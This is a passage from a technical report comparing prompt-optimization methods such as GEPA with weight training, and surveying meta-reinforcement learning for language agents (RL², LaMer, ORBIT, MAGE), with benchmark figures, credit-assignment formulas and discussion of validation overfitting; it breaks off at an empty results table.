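The paper's best-known claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. But GEPA gained only 1.7 points on that benchmark, and GRPO finished below the original prompt. When all rollouts are counted, GEPA used about a sixth as many as GRPO on average. Most of these were for scoring candidates, and GEPA needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts.

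The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents the search had missed, while GRPO learned from a numerical reward. GEPA's lead could therefore come from the richer feedback as well as from learning through text. Most GRPO runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but the gap was similar when GRPO trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer.

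With GPT-4.1 mini and roughly equal budgets, the average rose from 53.0 to 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. Merging raised GEPA's average to 66.4 but lowered its average with Qwen to 52.4, largely because the IFBench score fell to 28.2.

### Later tests

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, asks whether the criticism and evolution are necessary. As a control, Chen has a language model write prompts from randomly chosen examples of the task and keeps the one that scores best on validation tasks. With GPT-4.1 mini, the control matched GEPA's average across the same six benchmarks, using 1,761 rollouts per benchmark instead of 3,936.

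The averages are equal, but the results differ by task. GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, while the control did better on IFBench and PUPA. Chen used a single random seed and did not match the budgets. On HoVer, a short run of the control did poorly, so the average includes a longer run with about as many rollouts as GEPA.

In Chen's own runs with Qwen3 8B, GEPA again outperformed MIPROv2, averaging 62.5 against 57.6. Merging lowered the IFBench score well below that of the original prompt, as it had in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments. But the original prompt scored 47.3 on AIME, 20 points more than in those experiments, where even GRPO training did not raise the score that high. The starting scores evidently depend heavily on the setup.

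In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA with two newer reasoning models, using Claude Opus 4.8 to revise the prompts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model, and with Qwen it returned the original prompt. This does not directly contradict the earlier gains, because these models were given the relevant passages and did not have to search for them.

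In DeepSeek's MATH-500 run, the first revision added instructions to output only the final answer and to prefer exact values to decimals. The second added the expected format for multiple-choice answers. Two further proposals failed on the small training batch. Much of the gain therefore came from changes in how the model presented its answers. Chen did not repeat the comparison with GRPO, and neither did Giummarra and colleagues.

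Other studies found no gain. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), about 8,000 evaluations did not produce a prompt that brought Qwen3-8B closer to human answers on when to endorse someone's actions. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no significant accuracy gains on frontier reasoning models, and all six of its methods tied on 190 problems from Humanity's Last Exam. The paper argues that a better prompt can correct how a model carries out a task but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

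That limit doesn't hold if the feedback supplies the knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for an unfamiliar AMD chip, and the feedback function looked up the sections of the technical manuals relevant to each error. The programs' average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4.3% to 30.5%. In this experiment, GEPA searched for the best program for each task, so the result doesn't measure performance on unseen tasks. However, a single prompt from the search achieved 26.9% without access to the manuals.

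### Overfitting to the validation tasks

A search that scores many candidates on the same validation tasks tends to choose one that was lucky on them. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the gain that luck alone would produce if no candidate were really better than the original:

expected best gain ≈ (σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of validation tasks, k is the number of candidates, and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the candidate's score and the original's. DeepSeek's HotpotQA run had 100 validation tasks, nine candidates and a σ of 0.181, so luck would explain a gain of 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt gained only 1.3 points on the validation tasks and lost 0.8 on the test. In the MATH-500 run, luck would explain about 3.4 points of the 6.0-point gain, but most of the gain carried over to the test.

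The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it treats the candidates as independent. SkillOpt, which edits a skill file and accepts only changes that raise the validation score, showed a larger reversal. With Qwen on HotpotQA, it raised the validation score from 62.0 to 77.6, but the test score was 3.2 points lower than with the original prompt.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes what happens when most revisions are harmful. If every revision lowers true accuracy by 2 points, and measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of revisions will still look like improvements. Measurement overstates their accuracy by about 3 points on average, so they appear to gain about 1 point while actually losing 2. A loop that accepts these revisions will lower true accuracy while its measured score improves.

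More validation tasks reduce this problem, but halving the noise takes four times as many tasks. *ESPO* (2026) resamples the validation tasks and favours prompts that do well across the samples. Starting from deliberately bad prompts, it averaged 74.7% over seven datasets, while GEPA averaged 70.9%, and ESPO's prompts were often shorter.

Held-out tasks protect against lucky scores but not against a bad objective. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's metric, the search found a prompt with irrelevant trivia that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model mostly copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. This report later discusses the separate dispute over whether such selection can also shape a model's goals.

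### Cost and transfer between models

In Chen's tests with GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA cost an average of $11.34 per benchmark, including the final test, compared with $7.70 for the simple control. The main expense is scoring every promising candidate on all the validation tasks. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cut full validations from 30 to 20, and at least one of its variants had the best result in seven of ten model-dataset combinations.

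Longer prompts also use more tokens each time the model runs. On MATH-500, GEPA's prompt raised Qwen's input from about 163 to 1,414 tokens per problem. Total tokens rose by 63%, even though the model wrote shorter answers and finished sooner. MIPROv2's prompts can be longer still, up to 9.2 times as long as GEPA's, because they include worked examples.

A prompt can be reused with another model, unlike a change to one model's weights. When Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts with Qwen3 8B and used them with GPT-4.1 mini, its scores rose by 9.0 points on average, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 mini itself. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), however, prompts that GEPA had evolved with DeepSeek did worse than hand-written ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on GLM 5 in algebra. These results are compatible because Agrawal and colleagues compared the transferred prompts with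 very basic ones, and a transferred prompt can be better than a one-line instruction but worse than a prompt a person wrote carefully.

### Turning reflections into instructions

*METAREFLECTION* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) turns notes like Reflexion's into general instructions during a training phase. A GPT-4 agent attempts four training tasks and writes a reflection on each failure. The model then combines these reflections with the existing instructions. In one example, an early instruction was to add a person's profession when searching for them, and a later reflection recommended adding a film's release date. The model can keep both rules or replace them with a broader one about adding identifying details to any search.

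The program tests the new instructions on the same four tasks and up to five random validation tasks, and reverts to the old instructions unless the new ones do better. It allows up to three attempts per batch. With so few tasks, one lucky answer raises measured accuracy by at least 11 percentage points, so the check can easily accept a harmful revision.

Gupta and colleagues report that MetaReflection raised accuracy by 4% to 16.8% over plain GPT-4. It beat ProTeGi on every benchmark where they compared the two, and ProTeGi needed up to 17 times as many model calls. However, the HotpotQA test favoured the method because it included only questions that the agent had consistently failed but could answer after reflecting up to three times.

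### Evolving the procedure that writes the context

GEPA and MetaReflection each use a fixed procedure to improve the text. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) evolves the procedure itself. The paper calls this procedure a "skill", meaning a skill for building contexts rather than for doing the task. It can contain code, templates, instructions for analysing errors and rules for retrieving information.

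The search has two levels:

s* = argmax J_val(c*(s)), where c*(s) = argmax J_train(c; s)

At the lower level, an agent follows a procedure and uses the results of training tasks to build the best context it can. The context consists of files and code, so it can be a short prompt or a large searchable collection. At the upper level, another agent reads the earlier procedures, the contexts they produced and their scores, then writes a new procedure. The program keeps the new context only if it does better on validation tasks than the best one so far. The lower level is analogous to training a network, and the upper level to improving the training algorithm.

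Ye and colleagues tested the method in finance, chemistry, medicine, law and AI safety. On average, it scored 16.9% higher than the best earlier methods in relative terms, so a score of 50 would rise to about 58. The contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. Training was 13.6 times faster than with ACE and needed 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

The developers reported these results themselves, and the upper level repeatedly selects on validation scores, so it can overfit in the same way. A control like Chen's would also be useful here, with an agent writing the same number of procedures without seeing the earlier ones and the program keeping the best. The difference between the method's results and the control's would show how much the method learns from its history.

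## Meta-reinforcement learning over several episodes

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a model's weights so that it learns more from its context or other memory, whereas prompt optimization improves the text the model receives. In an inner loop, the agent plays several episodes of one task with fixed weights and adapts using what it retains from earlier episodes. An outer loop then adjusts the weights according to the rewards from all of these episodes, and the process repeats over many tasks. Algorithm distillation also produces a network that learns in context, but it does so by imitating recorded behaviour. Meta-RL doesn't need these records because it trains directly on the agent's own rewards.

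### RL² and the return of a whole trial

In each trial of RL², Duan and colleagues have the agent play a fixed number of episodes of one randomly drawn task. At every step, the recurrent network receives the current state, its last action and reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its hidden state carries over from one episode to the next within the trial. The outer loop maximizes the expected discounted reward over the whole trial, which amounts to minimizing regret. Training can therefore reinforce an action that yields no reward in the first episode but reveals something useful for the second.

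In one test, an agent navigated mazes that it saw only as first-person images. The agent trained on trials of two episodes, with the maze and the target fixed within each trial. In 1,000 new mazes, its successful routes took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It did not improve further over three more episodes, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

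On bandit tasks, RL² did about as well as the standard algorithms, except in the hardest setting. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 on average, while the Gittins index, a method based on the optimal Bayesian solution, earned 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it reached the index's level. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

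Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested the same idea in the same year in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). (Their "episode" is what this report calls a trial.) They trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each, then froze its weights. On new bandits, it had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher than the Gittins index. Without the reward in its input, it did no better than chance. The results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run may be worse.

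Wang and colleagues emphasize that the procedure in the network's memory can differ completely from the algorithm that trained its weights, because the procedure adapts to the training tasks. Suppose one of two arms pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A single win on either arm raises the probability that it is the better one from 50% to 90%. UCB doesn't use what this win implies about the other arm, whereas a network trained on such pairs can learn to use it. This adaptation can be a disadvantage when the tasks change. For example, RL² generalized less well than algorithm distillation to bandits with the good arms reversed.

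### Uncertainty as part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive view describes what an ideal agent would do over a trial. The agent has a belief b, which gives a probability to every task M that it might be facing. After it takes action a in state s and receives reward r and a new state s′, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(M) ∝ b(M) · P(s′, r | s, a, M)

It then treats the state and the belief together as its situation. The value of that situation is

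V(s, b) = maxₐ E[r + γ · V(s′, b′)],

where E averages over the possible tasks according to b. A reset returns s to a starting state but leaves b as it was. Exploration needs no separate bonus, because an informative action leads to a belief with which the agent can earn more later.

For example, suppose a trial has three episodes, and in each one the agent presses one of two buttons. The first button always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent believes there is a 40% chance that it gives 1. In a single episode, the first button is better, because the second has an expected reward of only 0.4. Over the whole trial, pressing the first button every time gives a total of 1.5. If the agent starts with the second button, it has a 40% chance of getting a total of 3. Otherwise, it gets 0 in the first episode, switches to the first button and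 ends with a total of 1. The expected total is 1.8, so the ideal agent tries the second button first.

The result also depends on how much later episodes count. If each episode counts γ times as much as the one before, trying the uncertain button is worthwhile only if γ + γ² is more than 0.5, which requires γ to be above about 0.37.

Duan and colleagues trace this treatment of an unknown task to control theory from 1960. Dynamic programming can solve such problems in principle, but there are usually too many possible beliefs for this to be practical. In Dark Room, for example, the belief depends on which cells could still contain the goal, and the number of possible sets of cells is enormous. Meta-RL replaces the exact calculation with training. The hidden state of RL² can serve as an approximate belief, although it need not consist of probabilities.

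*VariBAD* (2019) represents the agent's belief about the task explicitly. One network takes the history as input and outputs a probability distribution over compact descriptions of the task. The policy receives this distribution along with the current state, so it can be an ordinary network without its own memory, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out. In a small grid world, the agent did almost as well as the ideal Bayesian agent, and from the third episode it matched an agent that had known the goal from the start.

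The Decision-Pretrained Transformer approximates posterior sampling, which can be much less efficient at exploring than the ideal agent. In Dark Room, posterior sampling walks straight to one possible goal, so it searches at most eight new cells per episode, while an agent that takes its uncertainty into account when planning can search 20.

Later systems replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) uses two transformers to reduce the computation needed for long histories. The first condenses each episode into a list of numbers, and the second combines these lists into a description of the task. With ten episodes of 50 steps each, a single transformer over the whole history would compare 250,000 pairs of steps. The two-level version needs about 25,100 comparisons, and fewer if it reuses the summaries of finished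 episodes.

### How LaMer trains a language model

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied this approach to language models. Their method, LaMer, uses trials of up to three episodes:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. If it succeeds, the trial ends. If it fails, it writes a reflection on its mistakes and a plan for the next attempt, much as in Reflexion.
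3. The environment returns to the same initial state, and the model tries again with its earlier transcripts and reflections in context.
4. After a group of such trials, the outer loop updates the weights.

Unlike Reflexion, LaMer also trains the model to write the reflections, using the reward that follows them, so reflections that lead to success become more likely.

The return of an action has two parts. Within episode n, the return from step t onwards is

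gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γ_step · rₜ₊₁ + γ_step² · rₜ₊₂ + …

LaMer adds the discounted returns of the later episodes in the trial:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ_traj · g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ_traj² · g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

Here γ_step discounts rewards within an episode, and γ_traj is the cross-episode discount factor, which was 0.6 in the main experiments. Suppose the three episodes have returns of 0, 0 and 1, with no discounting within episodes. Actions in the first episode then receive 0 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.6² × 1 = 0.36:

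| Return credited to the actions in | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-episode training | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LaMer | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 |

The outer loop changes the weights θ in the direction of the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₙ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | sₜ⁽ⁿ⁾, H⁽ⁿ⁾) · Aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾]

H⁽ⁿ⁾ is the memory of the earlier episodes, and A is the action's advantage over comparable actions. If first-episode actions in a group of trials have an average return of 0.2, an action from a failed first episode with a return of 0.36 has an advantage of +0.16, so it becomes more probable. In single-episode training, an action in a failed episode has a return of zero, so it becomes less probable whenever other attempts in the group succeed.

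The formula assigns 0.36 to the actions in the first episode even if they did not help and the third attempt succeeded by luck. Training relies on many trials to average out such coincidences.

A trial ends at the first success, so the agent gets no reward for succeeding again. Ignoring the discount within episodes, a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. If the cross-episode discount factor were 1, the objective would be the probability of succeeding within three attempts.

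### LaMer's results

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with its extended reasoning off, separately for each environment. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. In MineSweeper, it uncovers a grid without hitting hidden mines, which stay in the same place throughout a trial. WebShop is the simulated shopping site on which Reflexion had originally failed. The best single-episode method was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state. It received 24 independent attempts per task and LaMer received eight trials of three episodes. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once:

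| Environment | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single-episode | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Single-episode | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | Single-episode | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer led by 11.8 points in Sokoban, 19.3 in MineSweeper and 13.9 in WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On the first attempt, it was 7.9 points behind in MineSweeper and 5.6 behind in WebShop, as one would expect if the agent gives up some immediate success for information. But LaMer led on every attempt when Jiang and colleagues repeated the Sokoban and MineSweeper experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, so an early deficit isn't inevitable.

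The agent trained on single episodes hardly benefited from retries. On its second attempt at MineSweeper, it solved about 6% of the tasks it had failed, compared with 40% for LaMer. This was partly because single-episode training had made its behaviour more uniform, so it often repeated the same moves. It also had no memory of its earlier attempts in this comparison. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer, its score after three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in MineSweeper but fell to 74.0% in WebShop, leaving LaMer ahead by 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points respectively.

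This control is fairer, but it still leaves two explanations. LaMer trained with such a memory and received credit across episodes, while the agent with single-episode training did neither. Training a model with the memory in its context but without cross-episode credit would separate the two effects.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the cross-episode discount factor and found that about 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and WebShop, and about 0.9 in MineSweeper. They take the higher value to mean that MineSweeper benefits more from strategic exploration in early attempts. In Sokoban the agent can see the whole board, so it has less to discover.

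In a third set of experiments, they changed what the agent retained between episodes. The scores are percentages solved after three attempts:

| Retained | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone scored highest in every environment, although only by half a point in Sokoban. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections provide shorter and more focused guidance. In Sokoban, training with transcripts alone scored lower than single-episode training. *Learn2Play Bench* found the opposite ranking on average, with full transcripts ahead of Reflexion. Its models were larger and had no special training for the task, whereas LaMer trained a small model to write useful reflections.

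LaMer took about twice as long to train because each episode of a trial has to wait for the one before it, while independent attempts can run in parallel. Working in sequence may have an advantage, though, because independent attempts may all make the same mistake. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) gives this as a reason to train search agents in a similar way.

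### ORBIT and unseen games

LaMer's main tests used new instances of the same kinds of task it had trained on. Lin and colleagues object to this kind of evaluation because it makes learning in context hard to distinguish from memorizing the environment. They are criticizing a concurrent method whose objective is a discounted version of their own. The description fits LaMer, although they cite a different paper.

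The objection is only partly justified for LaMer. Memorizing how MineSweeper works would help on the first attempt, but LaMer's advantage appeared on the second and third. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on four types of household task in ALFWorld and tested it on two others. It solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for single-episode training, and 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. However, the new tasks take place in the same simulated household, and cooling an object closely resembles heating one, which was in the training set.

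Lin and colleagues' own method, ORBIT, separates training tasks from test tasks more cleanly. They train the model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified form of Blackjack, then test it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model keeps its full transcripts but is not instructed to write reflections. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ORBIT as extending LaMer's idea to a wider range of training tasks.

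ORBIT also assigns credit more simply than LaMer. A trial always has three episodes, and its reward is the number that succeed. GRPO compares this total with the average of four trials on the same task and gives every action in the trial the same advantage. If the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1, so every action in the last trial receives +1 and every action in the first receives −1. This rewards the agent for reusing a solution, which LaMer does not do, but it doesn't identify which episode produced the useful information.

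The table shows how often Qwen3-8B succeeded in its third episode:

| Unseen game | No extra training (%) | Single-episode training (%) | ORBIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 45 | 55 |
| Mastermind | 27 | 21 | 59 |

Single-episode training on the same five games accounts for most of the gain in mazes, but it made the model worse at Mastermind, where the agent has only three guesses per episode to find one of 120 codes and so has to combine clues from several episodes. ORBIT's 38-point lead in Mastermind is therefore stronger evidence than its maze results that it learned to use its history.

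The evidence on exploration is more modest. After failing a maze once, the untrained model visited 1.64 new cells on its second attempt, the model with single-episode training visited 4.11, and ORBIT visited 4.69. Single-episode training, which gives no reward for later episodes, therefore produced about four-fifths of ORBIT's increase over the untrained model.

Lin and colleagues also report that ORBIT raised Qwen3-14B's average score over the two games to the level of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, though they show this only in a graph, without exact numbers. The only experiment they describe with Qwen3-14B is their study of model size, in which they selected the version with the best third-episode score on the test games, so the comparison may overstate ORBIT's benefit. It shows that a small model can match a much larger one at two short games, but not that it learns equally well in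 general. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.2.

Larger Qwen models gained most in the third episode. First-episode scores rose only modestly with size and could fall for the largest model, which is consistent with that model using early attempts to gather information.

### MAGE and adapting to opponents

In a game, the unknown part of the task can be how the opponent plays. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model in three-episode trials, each against a single opponent. In noughts and crosses, the opponents play at random, follow a preferred pattern or use a search program. In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, they are aggressive, conservative or in between. The model doesn't know which opponent it has and must work out the opponent's habits from its own reflections, which it keeps from one game to the next.

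MAGE rewards the improvement from one episode to the next:

Rₙ′ = Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, with R₀ = 0

Without discounting, these improvements add up to the result of the last episode. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the results 0, 0, 1 produce improvements of 0, 0 and 1, and the results 1, 1, 1 produce 1, 0 and 0. Both add up to 1, so the agent can lose early games without reducing its total if this helps it win the last one. With the discount factor of 0.6 that Yang and colleagues use, the second sum is larger, so early wins have some extra value.

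They compared MAGE with GiGPO and with their own run of LaMer, again using Qwen3-4B. The scores are success rates in percent:

| Environment | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| WebShop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

MAGE only tied with single-episode training in poker, where Yang and colleagues say that 65.6% is the theoretical maximum. They count a task as solved once any attempt has succeeded, so the success rate can't fall with more attempts, and the final scores matter more than the upward curves.

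LaMer scored below GiGPO on WebShop in MAGE's experiments but led it by almost 14 points in those of LaMer's developers. The two teams used different settings, including extended reasoning in MAGE's experiments. The ranking of these methods evidently depends heavily on how a team implements them.

Yang and colleagues also ran the control missing from the LaMer experiments, in which the model trained on several episodes with reflections in context but each episode received credit only for its own result. The model still improved from episode to episode, though its final scores were lower than MAGE's. Training with reflections in context therefore explains part of the benefit, and cross-episode credit can add to it. The form of that credit also mattered. A version that rewarded absolute results, as LaMer does, came close to MAGE in ALFWorld but improved by only about 0.8 points over successive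 episodes in WebShop.

MAGE was tested against two opponents that were absent from training. Against a stronger search program in noughts and crosses, its rate of draws rose from 81.2% to 100%. Against a near-optimal poker player, it reached 50.8%, which is again the theoretical limit according to Yang and colleagues. Neither opponent had much weakness to exploit, and sound play is enough to draw every game of noughts and crosses. These results therefore show that the model could defend itself, but not that it could discover and exploit an unfamiliar player's habits.

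### Transfer to new kinds of task

Evidence for transfer is strongest when the new task closely resembles the training tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer with more boxes in Sokoban and more mines in MineSweeper than it had trained on. Success rates fell for both LaMer and single-episode training, but LaMer still led by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards.

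Shala and colleagues trained an agent on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or closing a drawer. They report that it could then do two tasks that were not in its training set, closing a door and sweeping a block into a hole. The goals differed, but all the tasks used the same arm and table, and the same format for observations and actions.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) examines transfer between tasks that differ on the surface but share a hidden rule. In one example, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 in each of ten tasks. The answer is always 137 or 793, but nobody tells the agent this. An agent that treats each task separately needs up to ten guesses per task, even if it halves the range each time, while one that notices the pattern needs at most two.

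Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could fail to adapt even when the rule was simple. Sometimes they didn't look for a pattern, and sometimes they recognized it but didn't act on it reliably. They could also rely too heavily on explicit information about the rule and do worse at the task. Newer models may do better.

Mittal and colleagues then trained models with GRPO on whole sequences of related tasks. The gains carried over both to new hidden rules and to games that were not in the training set, which suggests that the models had learned a general way of using experience. To find out where the gains came from, the team let one agent play the first K tasks and another continue from its history. The score on the remaining tasks is

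R(A → B) = r_K+1 + … + r_N,

where A gathers the experience and B uses it. Changing only A measures how informative its exploration was, while changing only B measures how well it uses a given history. Training improved both abilities, and which improved more depended on the game.

This result and ORBIT's are the best evidence here for transfer to new kinds of task, but both teams trained and tested on short text games with clear outcomes. They did not test whether a model trained on such games also learns faster from repeated attempts at programming or office work, where episodes can be much longer and success harder to judge.

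The feedback during training also affects transfer. Mittal and colleagues told some models only whether they had succeeded, and showed others the right answer after every task. The models that trained with less information adapted more reliably when the conditions changed.

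## How learning in context differs from training the weights

An agent can store the same lesson in its context or in its weights. *EE-MCP* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent 17 steps failing to find the print dialog in Chrome. A language model compared failed and successful attempts and stored the rule that Ctrl+P opens the dialog. With this rule in its context, the agent finished the task in one step. Training could instead have changed the weights until the agent pressed Ctrl+P without reading the rule.

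Learning in context and training the weights could produce the same behaviour, but they differ in the resources they require, how widely their effects apply and how easy they are to undo. Some of these differences come from how each method works, while others only reflect how developers currently work.

### Storage, updates and examples

A context holds far less than a set of weights. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) limits a playbook to 2,048 tokens. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a full playbook carries at most about 4 kilobytes. The larger of the paper's two models has 4 billion parameters, which take up 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. These figures are upper limits on storage and don't measure how much the agent has learned. A developer can keep a much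 larger library outside the context, but only the part that fits in the context window can affect a given call.

GRPO changes the weights by a fixed formula, and each training step in Kim and colleagues' experiments combines 64 attempts, eight at each of eight tasks. A text update instead depends on a language model's judgement, often about a single attempt. The model can use an error message directly, whereas a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information.

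The mechanism implies the formula but not the loss of the error message. *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains weights on actions that an agent chose after reading written feedback.

Learning from text usually takes fewer attempts than training the weights, as it did when GEPA was compared with GRPO. One episode can be enough if the lesson is a simple fact or instruction. In a task from Kim and colleagues, an agent had to "like" all of a year's payments to and from its user's roommates. It failed, wrote four tips about checking payments in both directions and checking every one, and succeeded on the next three attempts. A single gradient step would normally change behaviour much less, because developers keep the steps small.

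However, weight training doesn't always need thousands of attempts. He et al. started with 44 demonstrations from a stronger model, and their Chrome agent then solved 35 of 45 tasks, up from 27. How many examples an agent needs depends heavily on whether they show the right action or the agent has to find it by trial and error.

### Cost and reach

A 10,000-token playbook that a model reads on a million calls adds 10 billion input tokens. If caching cut their cost by 82.6%, as it did in the ACE test, they would cost the same as 1.74 billion uncached tokens.

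Trained weights add nothing to the prompt, but training costs money. Suppose input costs $1 per million tokens and a training run costs $1,000. The playbook then costs one cent per call without caching, so its total cost exceeds that of training after 100,000 calls, or after about 575,000 with caching. These prices are only illustrative, but they show why text suits lessons that few calls need. A lesson can also save more than it costs, for example by replacing 17 steps with one.

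Learning in context requires the model to process the retained text on every call, but it doesn't determine the text's length or the price per token.

A change to the weights can affect everything the model does, while a lesson in the context affects only the calls that include it. Kim and colleagues keep a separate playbook for each task, so 100 games of Mastermind have 100 playbooks. A gradient step based on one game would change the model that plays all 100.

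How many people a lesson reaches depends on how the provider deploys it. A provider can put the same playbook in every customer's prompt or train separate weights for a single customer. Sharing lessons more widely can do harm. In early experiments by He and colleagues, keyboard shortcuts for the code editor VS Code ended up in the experience bank for Chrome, and the agent pressed them in Chrome. The team then filtered the bank by application.

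### Forgetting and undoing

Different tasks share the same weights, so training on one can damage performance on another. Ge and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on competitive programming problems and tested it on MBPP, which has simpler problems. Training with GRPO lowered its MBPP score by 4.2 percentage points. Their own method, which also trains on the agent's earlier successes to prevent forgetting, raised the score above the original model's.

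Learning in context leaves the weights fixed, so the model keeps its old abilities. Text can interfere with them while it is in the context, but they return in full once it is removed. For example, adding an experience bank reduced the number of Chrome tasks solved by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model, from 22 to 18. The stored text can still lose information, as in context collapse.

Deleting the whole store restores the original agent exactly. Deleting one entry is just as easy, but it may not undo all of that entry's effects. If a false tip shaped five later attempts, the lessons from those attempts stay in the store.

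A developer can also undo weight training by going back to a saved copy, at the price of everything the model has learned since. Removing one lesson is harder. After three updates the weights are

θ₃ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃,

and training computed Δ₂ and Δ₃ for a model that already included Δ₁. Subtracting Δ₁ therefore doesn't give the weights that the model would have had without the first update. This difference follows from the mechanism, but developers can reduce it by keeping each change separate. He and colleagues use LoRA with a rank of 8, which represents the change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing these numbers removes the whole change.

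### Reading a lesson and moving it to another model

A person can read a playbook and reject a false or dangerous tip before the agent uses it. Nobody can review billions of weights this way, although developers can inspect the training examples.

A readable lesson may not be the cause of a change in behaviour. In one Mastermind game, the agent scored 0.67 out of 1 on its first attempt, stored a single tip recommending a 1 in the second position, and then solved the game on its next three attempts. Kim and colleagues note that this sequence doesn't show that the tip caused the success. They also found 301 tips in the playbooks for 100 MBPP problems, but the agent had already solved 94 of these problems on its first attempt, before it had any tips. A reader can judge whether a lesson is sensible, but measuring its effect requires removing or replacing it, as Zhao and colleagues did with ReasoningBank.

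Text can also move to another model, as GEPA's prompts did, whereas a change to one network's weights usually has no meaning in a different network. But the text may not help the new model, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's lower score with an experience bank suggests. In that case, He and colleagues attribute the result to the model's weaker instruction following and its lack of built-in support for tool calls.

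Developers who have kept the data can repeat weight training on a new model, but they have to pay for another training run, and examples based on the old model's mistakes may be less useful to the new one.

### An experience bank with and without fine-tuning

Several methods combine the two kinds of learning. In *EE-MCP*, the agent can click and type like a person or call an application's functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and software. Claude Sonnet 4 demonstrates tasks, and Qwen3-VL-8B learns to imitate it. A language model also compares successful and failed attempts and writes short rules for an experience bank, which it sorts by skill. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved:

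| Method | Chrome (45 tasks) | VS Code (30 tasks) | LibreOffice Calc (45 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
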